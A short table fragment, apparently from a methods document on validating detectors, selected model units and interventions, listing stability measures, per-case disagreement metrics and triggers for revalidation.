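| Stability measure | Spread of performance between sites, and between refits if the provider plans any | Overlap between selections from at least 100 resamples and from other defensible methods, compared with chance and with close correlates | Size of the effect across repeated selections and strengths of the change |
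| Disagreement on individual cases | Share of cases on which equally good detectors differ | Share of cases for which another run would name different units | Answers corrected and answers spoiled, counted separately |
| Triggers for revalidation | New model version, prompt template, numerical precision or user group; alarm rate or labelled sample outside set limits | Any change to the model's weights or to the selection method | Any change to the weights, the units or the strength of the change |
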